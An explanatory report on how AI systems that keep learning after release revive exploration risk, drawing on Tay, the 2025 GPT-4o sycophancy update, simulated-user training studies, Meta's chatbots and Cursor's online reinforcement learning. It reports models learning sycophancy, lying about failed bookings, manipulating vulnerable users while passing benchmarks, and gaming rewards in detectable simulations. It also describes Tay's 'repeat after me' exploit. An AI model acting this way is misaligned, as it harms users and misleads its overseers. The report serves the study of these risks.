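# Continual learning after deployment and the return of real-world exploration risk

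## What exploration risk is and how freezing a model limits it

Continual learning is lasting change in an AI agent's behaviour caused by its experience after release. The change may be stored in the parameters of the agent's model or in notes that the agent saves and rereads. Commercial language models have mostly not learned this way, because their developers finish training them before testing and releasing them. Companies and research groups are now building agents that keep learning while people use them. These agents raise an old problem from reinforcement learning: a system that learns by trying things can do damage while it tries.

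### Learning by trial

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The rule that maps a situation to an action is the agent's policy. For the agents discussed here, the policy is usually a language model. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over the long run. The agent has to discover which actions earn reward by trying them, because it isn't told the right ones. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat this trial-and-error search as one of the field's two distinguishing features. The other is that a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it.

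At every step, such an agent can either exploit, by taking the action that has worked best so far, or explore, by taking an action whose outcome is uncertain but can inform later choices. It needs to do both, because it may repeat a mediocre action forever if it only exploits, and it never uses what it learns if it only explores. The simplest compromise is called epsilon-greedy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as taking the best-known action with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. If ε is 0.05, an agent that makes a thousand choices a day makes about fifty of them at random.

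Exploration risk is the chance that trying an uncertain action does real, possibly irreversible harm. Fifty random moves a day carry almost no such risk in a video game, but they carry much more when made by a drone or by software with access to a company's servers.

### The safe-exploration problem of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave a description of the problem that researchers still cite. It listed safe exploration as one of five accident problems. Safe exploration is unusual among them because it can arise even when the designer has specified the goal correctly. The system does harm because it acts before it knows enough. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

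They start by contrasting the real world with Atari games, where a bad move can at worst lose some score. In the real world, a bad move can destroy the agent, as when a robot helicopter crashes, or leave it in a state it can't escape. Common exploration methods don't try to avoid this. Epsilon-greedy explores by picking actions at random, and R-max even treats whatever the agent hasn't tried as promising. The agent also can't start over after a loss, as it could in a game. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), who build agents that learn during deployment, make the same point about software in *CLaaS*. They say that an agent can sample its actions only once in a given live scenario, because the environment is hard to reset.

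The 2016 paper makes two further points that apply directly to language models. Sophisticated exploration may be more dangerous than random exploration, because an agent that follows a coherent but bad plan for a long time can do more damage than one that acts at random. But even a little prior knowledge can make exploration safer. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know very little about tigers to see which is safer.

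Engineers at the time mostly dealt with the danger by hard-coding, for example with a routine that made the helicopter climb whenever it came too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works where few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. They doubted that it would work for an agent that runs a power grid, and listed six more general routes:

- Change what the agent maximises. In place of average reward it could optimise the worst case, or keep the probability of a very bad result below some limit, or accept a penalty for variance.
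- Start from demonstrations by experts, so that the agent needs less exploration and can keep close to behaviour that already works.
- Explore in simulation, and behave more cautiously outside it. The paper expected that some real-world exploration would probably always remain necessary.
- Bound the exploration to a region where even the worst action is recoverable. A quadcopter high above the ground has time to be wrong.
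- Let the agent try only those actions from which a second, trusted policy could rescue it.
- Ask a human before any risky action. The agent may explore too often or too fast for this, it has to judge for itself which actions deserve a question, and it needs something safe to do while it waits for the answer.

The paper also flagged systems with "a continual cycle of learning and deployment" as an open research problem under the third of these, because a developer would have to update the policy from simulations that only roughly match the real consequences. For most of the following decade, few people needed to solve this problem for language models.

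The problem persisted. Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind built the toy test suite that the 2016 paper had asked for, with safe exploration among its tests, and published it as *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied systems, still lists unsafe exploration as a current weakness of agents that learn by reward. Some remedies have improved but remain incomplete. *SafeExplorer* (2026) pairs a learning robot with a recovery controller that steps in when a fall is near, which is close to the trusted-policy idea. All its experiments run in simulation. Even with a controller that had a 97 per cent catch rate, the simulated robot fell about 9,600 times in training, which is more than most laboratories could afford on real hardware.

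### What freezing guarantees

Language models acquire their abilities differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model processes a huge amount of text and other material, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections. Developers then refine the model in post-training, using selected examples, human ratings and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. They alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification, then combine it with other software, release it and monitor it.

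A language model explores during training by attempting proofs or programs, and it earns reward for attempts that pass a check. But a wrong proof harms nobody, and the developer can run the task again. When training involves actions on a computer, the developer normally confines them to a sandbox, a closed environment that should keep them from reaching real systems. The model also starts this stage with a great deal of knowledge from human writing. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, observe that strong priors from human data reduced the reliance on exploration. The industry had combined two items from the 2016 list, demonstrations and simulated exploration, on an enormous scale and mainly because the combination worked so well.

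A frozen model is one whose weights do not change between its release and its next version. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explanatory article on continual learning, points out that a user who praises a good answer in a chat does not affect the weights. If a chatbot seems to remember somebody, the product has stored a few facts in a separate database that the model can consult.

Freezing the weights guarantees only that live outcomes don't change the policy they encode, but that guarantee is valuable. If a model takes a reckless shortcut on Tuesday without bad consequences, it is no more likely to take that shortcut with the next customer on Wednesday. The developer's tests also remain useful for longer, because the weights in use are the ones the developer tested.

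Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) complain in *Learning on the Job* that a deployed agent is no more capable on its last day than on its first. Every weight update also requires new evaluations and safety checks. *Position* (2026), which argues for continual learning in deployed systems, says that reinforcement-learning agents too typically stop learning once they are in use, and that such fixed policies would probably fail over long periods as conditions drift. Silver and Sutton consider this a safety problem in itself, because a fixed system cannot adapt when hardware breaks or society changes abruptly. The guarantee also holds only between versions. Developers train later versions on user feedback, so they do learn from deployment, slowly and with tests in between. How much protection remains depends on the time between versions, which the maker of one coding assistant has cut to a few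 hours.

### What freezing leaves open

A model can still explore when its weights are frozen. An AI agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser, a command line or a store of notes over many steps to reach a goal. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that will not start. The agent runs a command, reads the error message, and uses it to choose a different command. This is exploration because each command has an uncertain outcome that informs the next choice, even though the weights do not change. *EVOLvE* (2024) calls it in-context exploration, in which the model builds up a record of its own attempts in its input text and improves on the task without retraining. Freezing the weights does not prevent the harm this can cause, such as a command that deletes the user's files.

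Experience after release can alter later behaviour through three channels.

| Channel | What changes | How far the change reaches | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context within a session | The text that the model currently has before it | The rest of that session | End the session |
| Persistent memory | Text or other records that the agent keeps and uses in later sessions | Every later session that reads the record | Find the record and delete or correct it |
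| Weight updates | The model's numerical parameters | Everybody served by the updated model | Go back to a checkpoint, a version of the weights saved at one moment |

This report uses the term continual learning for persistent memory and weight updates, because only they outlast the session. Subramani, Arike and colleagues, in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, also count very long contexts as a weak form of continual learning, and they list an agent's tools and surrounding software as other places where changes can persist. This report treats an agent that rewrites its own tools or standing instructions as having written to persistent memory.

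An agent can still learn a lot through memory when its model is frozen. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that sells agent memory, ran two models through 97 simulated bank customer-service tasks, four times each, without changing their weights. After each conversation, the agent learned whether it had succeeded and wrote a short rule for next time. With only this feedback, Mistral Large reached 1.6 times the success rate it had without memory. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, it reached 2.6 times that rate. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent. The rules also carried over from one model to the other. An evaluator who tested either model without its notes would have tested a noticeably different agent. The feedback was always accurate, which can't be expected of real customers.

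Weight updates come in several forms. In online reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly deploys a policy, scores its live actions and updates it on those scores. In test-time training, the system updates weights while the model handles an input, then discards or keeps the changes. Fallah and colleagues' system stores what happened in live use and trains on it in the background, hidden behind an ordinary chat interface. On their one adversarial test task, this transferred better to new scenarios and caused less forgetting than leaving the same experience in the context.

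### Harm from the trial and harm from the lesson

A learning agent can cause two kinds of harm, which are often confused. Harm from the trial is damage done by the uncertain action, before the agent has learned anything from it. Harm from the lesson is damage done later, because the agent kept and applied a wrong or overly broad conclusion.

Suppose an agent that makes backups tries an unfamiliar setting to speed them up. If the setting wipes the disk, the trial itself causes the harm. Now suppose instead that the disk is a spare, the backup finishes in half the time, and the agent notes that the setting is a good one. If it applies that note a month later on a machine full of customer records and wipes them, the harm comes from what it learned in a harmless trial. Amodei and colleagues describe a case of this second kind, in which a robot finds that harsh chemicals clean a factory floor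 well and then uses them in an office, but they classify it as a problem of robustness to a change of surroundings.

A model can also learn a lesson that is accurate about the reward but still bad. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the designers intended. For example, a support agent rewarded for closing tickets may discover that it can close them without solving the problem. If it keeps learning after deployment, it will do this more and more.

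Frozen weights with no persistent memory confine any lesson to the session in which the agent learned it, but they don't prevent a destructive trial during that session. Only harm from the trial itself is exploration risk in the 2016 paper's sense, so a deployed agent that picks up bad habits is not yet evidence that exploration risk has returned.

### When a trial is worth making

The two are still connected, because whether a trial is worth the risk depends partly on whether the agent can retain what it learns. A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect.

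An agent has a known action that always gives a reward of 0.6. It also has an untried action that gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with a 0.3 chance that it gives 1. If the agent will act only once, it should choose the known action, because the untried one has an expected reward of only 0.3.

Now let the agent face the same choice H times and remember what it found. It tries the new action once. With probability 0.3 the action works, and the agent collects 1 on all H uses. With probability 0.7 it fails, and the agent collects nothing the first time and 0.6 on each of the remaining H − 1 uses. The expected total is

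0.3H + 0.7 × 0.6 × (H − 1) = 0.72H − 0.42,

against 0.6H for an agent that never tries. Trying wins once H exceeds 3.5, so from four uses onward (2.46 against 2.40). Over a thousand uses it is 719.58 against 600. The odds have not changed, and the trial still fails seven times in ten. The agent merely gets to use the answer more often.

How much the agent retains determines H. If it forgets everything after a task with one such choice, H is 1. If it has persistent memory, H is the number of times the choice will ever come up. If thousands of customers share the memory or the weights, H is the total across all of them.

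Suppose a failed trial also does damage worth D. If the agent counts the damage, its expected total falls by 0.7D, and trying is worthwhile only when H exceeds 3.5 + 5.83D. If D is 10, that means at least 62 uses. Counting the damage makes the agent more cautious, but for any finite D it will still try if H is large enough. This is one reason the 2016 list began with alternatives to maximising the average.

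If the damage falls on somebody else and the reward omits it, the threshold stays at 3.5. Over a thousand uses, if a failure does 200 in damage to a bystander, the true expected total falls to 579.58, below the 600 from never trying. The agent still calculates 719.58, so it goes ahead. According to *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), the standard reinforcement learning objective does not inherently account for the risks of exploration, and the usual fix is to add a separate cost and require the agent to keep it under a limit. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the harm in each recorded case and adjusts the outcome by a penalty before the policy learns from it, which in effect writes D into the reward. Both methods require somebody to have anticipated the harm.

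Retention also keeps an agent from repeating the same failure. With the same numbers and D = 1, the threshold is a little over 9 uses. Suppose an agent without lasting memory works through a hundred sessions of ten uses each. Every session is above the threshold, so the agent has reason to try the new action each time. If the action is the bad kind, the agent fails a hundred times, while an agent with memory fails only once.

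All of this assumes an agent that optimises over future uses, and a language model may not. Silver and Sutton describe present systems as aiming only at outcomes within the current episode. The effective H for such a model is the length of the session, however much its memory holds. But a developer can do the exploring instead, by letting the model vary its answers on live users and training on whatever scores best, and the developer's H is very large.

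### The claim and the main doubt

The claim is that agents that keep learning after deployment bring back exploration risk, because they try things in the real world again and gain more from each trial by keeping the results. Some reinforcement-learning experts hold similar views. A paper whose abstract appears on Mila's page for the researcher Tabitha Edith Lee argues that many safety problems of AI agents are instances of problems that reinforcement-learning researchers have studied for decades, because AI agents also make sequences of decisions with delayed consequences. Silver and Sutton, who want agents to learn much more from experience, look forward to real-world exploration methods that find behaviour radically different from what humans would do. They concede that this will increase certain risks and give people fewer chances to intervene, but they also expect agents to learn to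 notice when they are upsetting people and to change course.

The main reason to doubt this risk is that a pretrained model does not act at random. A robot under epsilon-greedy control has no information about electrical outlets, whereas a language model has been trained on a vast number of sentences about outlets, water and what happens when they meet. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) offers some experimental support. It had language models propose a short list of candidate actions from a very large set, and this found options worth trying far better than a baseline without a language model.

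Language models may even explore too little. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Only one set-up produced satisfactory exploration, and it required GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning and a summary of past results prepared by outside software. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that models without an explicit instruction to explore often settled early on an inferior option. These results are weak evidence about the agents of 2026, because the models are old and bandit problems don't include destructive actions such as deleting files. Training can also change the tendency to explore too little. *EVOLvE* reports that fine-tuning on examples of optimal exploration made smaller models explore better than larger ones.

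The doubt applies more strongly to the idea of an agent acting at random in a live system than to the 2016 paper's remark about coherent exploration. Random keystrokes seldom form a valid command, but a model that knows the system well can issue a valid command that deletes the database. Prior knowledge should make harmful trials rarer, but it may make the remaining ones more damaging. We need evidence of what deployed agents have done to tell which effect dominates.

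## Chatbots changed by their users' reactions

Chatbots provide the oldest evidence of what happens when a deployed system learns from the public. A chatbot without tools does harm through what people read and then believe or do, which is harder to count than damage such as a deleted database.

### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay that imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American girl. The official site, quoted by Snopes (2016), described an experiment in conversational understanding aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft had built Tay from public data and material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Microsoft told users that "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". It released few details of how this worked, and public accounts don't make clear whether conversations changed the model's parameters, added to a store of phrases,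 or only affected the exchange in progress.

Within hours, hostile users found that anyone who told Tay "repeat after me" could make it post whatever came next, and people soon competed to supply the most offensive text, as Walker (2016) reported in *Reason*. Microsoft sources told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity (*How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*), but it had no protection against an organised effort of this kind. In its first comment, published by Fortune (2016), Microsoft blamed Tay's learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate."

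Microsoft suspended the account about 16 hours after launch, when Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets. Two days after launch, Microsoft published an apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). The company said that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability, and that it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. Microsoft put Tay back online by mistake for a few hours the following week, but never relaunched it.

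Much of the evidence suggests that Tay copied users' words, although the popular account is that Twitter taught it racism in a day. *Repeat After Me*, flyingpenguin's commentary on the episode, quotes The Verge, which searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest simply repeated what users had written. Some nasty tweets were not copied this way. A report carried by Zeus News includes an admiring tweet and an insulting one about Caitlyn Jenner, neither of which users had asked Tay to repeat. Within the same 15 hours, Tay called feminism a "cancer" and said it loved feminism. This inconsistency looks less like a view absorbed from users than the output of a program matching each message to something similar in its data.

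When Tay repeated a phrase on command, it was not trying anything out and did not need to retain anything, so the result was neither harm from a trial nor harm from a lesson. Its unprompted insults may have been harm from a lesson, if they came from that day's users and not from the data Microsoft had collected earlier. Microsoft was arguably the one exploring, since it ran a public experiment with an uncertain outcome.

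The weakness that Tay's users exploited still exists in a different form. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed in experiments on small models that one ordinary user's votes can change what a feedback-trained model tells everyone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT doesn't learn from each user's vote as it arrives. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates since May 2024 to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models. For each update, engineers test many small training changes separately, combine them into one model, evaluate it and try it on a small group of users. Everybody else then receives a model with fixed weights. The April 2025 episode therefore involved a batch update.

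During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of honesty or good advice. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

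The tests before release didn't catch this. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. In the A/B test, which compares versions on randomly chosen users, people seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI gave their reaction more weight than the testers' unease. That test relied on votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which measure approval and so can't be expected to reveal that a model has become too good at winning it.

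OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was fully withdrawn roughly five days after its first release. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

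The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase. It kept training on user feedback, but said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

The harm came from what the model had learned. Training had made it a general habit to respond in ways users tend to like, and the release applied that habit to a vast number of conversations. OpenAI could reverse the change quickly because it had kept an earlier checkpoint. It is unclear how much the votes contributed, since OpenAI didn't publish separate measurements for each change and had also seen memory worsen the flattery in some cases.

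### Why approval rewards the wrong answer

A user can press thumbs-up within seconds of reading an answer. The harm from bad advice appears weeks later, usually outside the chat, and often nobody connects it with the conversation. The training data then includes the user's approval but no record of the harm.

Suppose people with a poor business plan ask a chatbot for its opinion. Half of them approve of an honest answer, and 70 per cent approve of a flattering one. Even if one in ten of the people it flatters later loses their savings, the average recorded rewards are still 0.5 for honesty and 0.7 for flattery, so the update favours flattery.

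The effect can be much larger than the gap in approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the usual training objective, in which the developer rewards high-scoring answers but penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the new policy, and π₀ is the starting one. KL measures how far apart the two policies are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. By a standard result, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

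In the business-plan example, suppose the starting model flatters 5 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, the reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of flattery by e², or about 7.4, and the trained model flatters 28 per cent of the time. With β at 0.05, the same gap multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 55, and the model flatters 74 per cent of the time, so a slight user preference for flattery has made it the usual answer.

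Making models more capable doesn't solve this problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that classes sycophancy as a form of reward hacking, says that larger models can be more sycophantic because they infer a user's biases more accurately. Prior knowledge may help a model avoid physical dangers such as electrical outlets, but it also helps the model work out what a user wants to hear.

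Some engineers see direct user feedback as a remedy for reward hacking. Developers often train a model against a reward model, which predicts people's ratings, and the model being trained can exploit the reward model's mistakes. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender, argues that real user signals lessen this problem. In live tests, training on them raised watch time by 0.610 per cent, against 0.537 per cent with a reward model. But even a perfect record of what users watched or liked would remove only the prediction errors, and people would still approve of some things that later hurt them.

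### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer repeats this process. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users and received the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained it on this feedback and used the new version in the next round. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users and gave the feedback, except in conversations about advice, where OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the feedback. The researchers prepared about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

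| Setting | What tended to earn approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as giving in to substance abuse | Encourage the wish and leave out its consequences |
| Help with a booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | A pleasant short-term experience after going ahead | Omit the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
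| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. The same happened with Gemma-2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters.

At first every simulated user could be influenced in this way. This was least realistic in the therapy setting, so the researchers reran that setting with only a minority of "gameable" users, who give positive feedback when a model influences them by harmful means. Even when just 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and to encourage harmful behaviour with them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main runs the background information hinted that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such hints.

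A hypothetical example shows how so small a group can be enough to reward harmful advice. Suppose 98 per cent of users approve of sound advice 80 per cent of the time and of harmful advice 10 per cent of the time, while the other 2 per cent approve of sound advice 30 per cent of the time and of harmful advice 90 per cent of the time. A model that always gives sound advice has an average approval of 79.0 per cent, and one that always gives harmful advice gets 11.6 per cent. A model that gives harmful advice only to the smaller group gets 80.2 per cent. The company sees a gain of about one percentage point over always giving sound advice, all of it from harming the most vulnerable users.

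Williams and colleagues tested two safeguards, and both did poorly. They mixed standard safety examples into every round of training, up to 75 per cent of the data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which made the problem harder to see. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it judged harmful before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of them. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful habits from the borderline cases that passed.

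Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and no difference from the original model when only 2 per cent of users were gameable. General tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. The researchers concluded that the developer would have to inspect answers to the kinds of prompts used in training, which outside evaluators usually can't do.

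No real person took part, and the researchers called the feedback in the advice setting unrealistic. Their argument requires only that a few people react like the simulated ones, and later work with human participants makes that more plausible. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that some effects of manipulative wording persisted a week later, and that susceptibility depended on framing and context and was not necessarily a fixed trait. If so, the 2 per cent need not be the same people every day. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested people in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health, and measured changes in both beliefs and decisions with real stakes. Neither study repeats the training loop, so they don't show how quickly a model would learn to manipulate people from their feedback.

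The damage in the simulation came mainly from what the model learned. The original model almost always behaved well outside the advice setting, and the training method explored only through random variation in its answers. When slightly worse answers won approval, the updates made the model give them regularly. With real users, though, each round of training would also be a set of trials on real people, and any bad behavior the model learned would make the next round's trials more harmful.

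### Meta's results with real users

Meta has run something close to this loop on the public. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when a user of the Meta AI chatbot would mark an answer with a heart, which users do for about one message in a thousand. They then compared three chat models, each on at least a million live prompts. The first was trained without the prediction, the second with a small weight on it beside helpfulness and safety, and the third with three times that weight. Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent with the smaller weight and 28 per cent with the larger. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both cases, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight.

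The models also became more effusive. Under heavy optimisation, they tended to end responses with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often give hearts when they say goodbye. The reward model also sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals, since users rarely give hearts to refusals.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's social chatbots, eight of them deployed after the public launch in July 2024. In week-long tests, all of those eight except version 12 raised engagement. A reward model trained on user traffic rated version 12's answers above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time (its win rate), but a measure of how much people used the chatbots fell by 2.9 per cent. Version 12 also used far more emojis. The team afterwards treated a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

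Nie and colleagues concluded that predicted user reactions should not be used directly as a reward for reinforcement learning. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, but not after a useful clarifying question. The team used the predictions only to help choose example answers for an earlier stage of training. This restriction is sensible, but the goal was still engagement. The team counted a rise in positive sentiment, from about 45 to 60 per cent of answers, as an improvement, though it could also be a sign of sycophancy.

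Measuring for longer would help where harm eventually drives people away, but it is harder to do. Han and colleagues found that hearts were associated with a greater chance of still using the product a week or more later, but warned that very long-term signals can be much more difficult to model. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) instead predicts several user behaviours over different periods, so that a developer can reward some and penalise others. Neither approach detects harm to people who keep using the product.

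Companies have a commercial reason to learn from users faster. Nie and colleagues trained one model on prompts sent to the latest version of a chatbot and another on prompts sent to older versions. The first produced 10.6 per cent more engagement per active user. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has gone further by retraining on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions.

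## A coding assistant retrained on live users every few hours

Cursor's coding assistant is the clearest documented case of online reinforcement learning in a commercial product. The company has used the method on two models: Tab, which suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and Composer, an agent that reads and rewrites files and runs commands. It released, scored and updated each model several times a day. All the published results come from Cursor, which reports percentage changes without base rates, sample sizes or margins of error.

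### Tab and the policy gradient

Cursor Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. It predicts what the programmer will do next. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Shomil Jain and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. One wrong suggestion does little damage, but many of them break a programmer's concentration, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing.

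A coding assistant can show fewer unwelcome suggestions by filtering the model's output without changing the model. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival of Cursor, did this. A small statistical model scored each situation on 11 features, and Copilot showed no suggestion if the score fell below 15 per cent. Cursor wanted the model itself to stop producing unwelcome suggestions, so it chose a policy gradient method.

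Such a method lets the policy act with some randomness, scores what it did, and changes the weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In symbols:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

Here s is the state of the programmer's code, a is what Tab does, and θ is the model's weights. The policy π(a | s, θ) is the probability that Tab does a in state s, R is the reward, and J is the average reward. The gradient ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest, so ∇ log π is the change that would make the action more likely. The reward sets how far the update goes in that direction, and a negative reward reverses it. E is the average over the states that come up and the actions this same policy picks in them.

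In Cursor's published example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is above zero only when p exceeds 25 per cent. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance earns 0.15 on average. One with a 10 per cent chance loses 0.15, so silence is better. The model never receives these odds and has to infer them from the code. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, since it also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

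The model trained this way made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the improvement came from dropping suggestions they would have rejected. The reward encouraged this change, which benefits programmers who are trying to concentrate.

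### Why each version has to go to users

The average in the formula is over on-policy data, meaning actions chosen by the policy that the developer is updating. After one update, records collected earlier describe what a slightly different model did.

Suppose that in some situation the old version showed suggestion A to 90 programmers and suggestion B to 10, and the new version would show each half the time. Engineers can use the old records to estimate how well the new version would do by giving each record of B five times its original weight and each record of A a little over half. But the estimate is noisy because half of it depends on the reactions of ten people. If the new version would sometimes show a suggestion C that the old one never showed, there are no records of C to reweight, so engineers can't score it until someone has seen it.

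Shomil Jain and colleagues conclude that Cursor has to deploy the new model and watch how it behaves to get fresh samples. In September 2025, they took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step, and they wanted to go faster. At 400 million requests a day, spread evenly, 25 to 33 million requests arrive in that time.

Under the simple reward, Tab learns only from suggestions that programmers see, which makes live trials even more necessary. A decision to show nothing earns 0, so its term in the formula vanishes. If Tab stopped offering a certain kind of suggestion altogether, it would never collect evidence that programmers had begun to want it.

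Exploration happens here on two levels, and the method requires both. The model varies its suggestions, and the company tests each new checkpoint on users without knowing whether it is better. The risk is small for Tab because a bad trial is usually a line of text that the programmer ignores. An accepted suggestion can contain a bug, but the programmer has had the chance to read it first.

### Composer's five-hour loop

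Composer can do more damage than Tab because it acts on the user's files and can run commands in a terminal. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor had extended the Tab method to Composer.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes the usual simulated training for a later Composer model. The system picks a problem, lets the agent attempt it several times in a simulated Cursor session, and updates the weights according to the quality of the solutions. The team also works hard to keep these samples on-policy, but fresh samples in a simulation require only computing time.

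Training on live use avoids two problems with simulation. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A model that plays the user will make mistakes that real users don't, and the agent then learns to suit the simulated user. The simulated computer is imperfect too. Cursor's Federico Cassano said in *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview published by the investor Sequoia Capital, that the model being trained can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

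Each cycle goes as follows:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training system calculates an update and applies it to all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its evaluation suites, looking for significant regressions.
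5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues give the same reason for speed as the Tab team did. The reward signal is noisy and needs large batches even when the data is fresh. Stale data would make training harder and more likely to reinforce a habit past the point where it still helps.

The evaluations in step 4 are the main difference from a system that updates itself without supervision. They include CursorBench, which *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Naman Jain, 2026) describes as tasks taken from the real sessions of Cursor's own engineers. It measures correctness, code quality, efficiency and how the agent interacts with the user. That list doesn't include damage to the user's system. Every task ends within a single session, so the suite can't detect problems that appear later. Users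 discover some of the faults that the offline suite misses. Jain says that tests on live traffic catch these regressions, for instance when a grader finds the output correct but a developer finds it worse to work with.

Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test among people using Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
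| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

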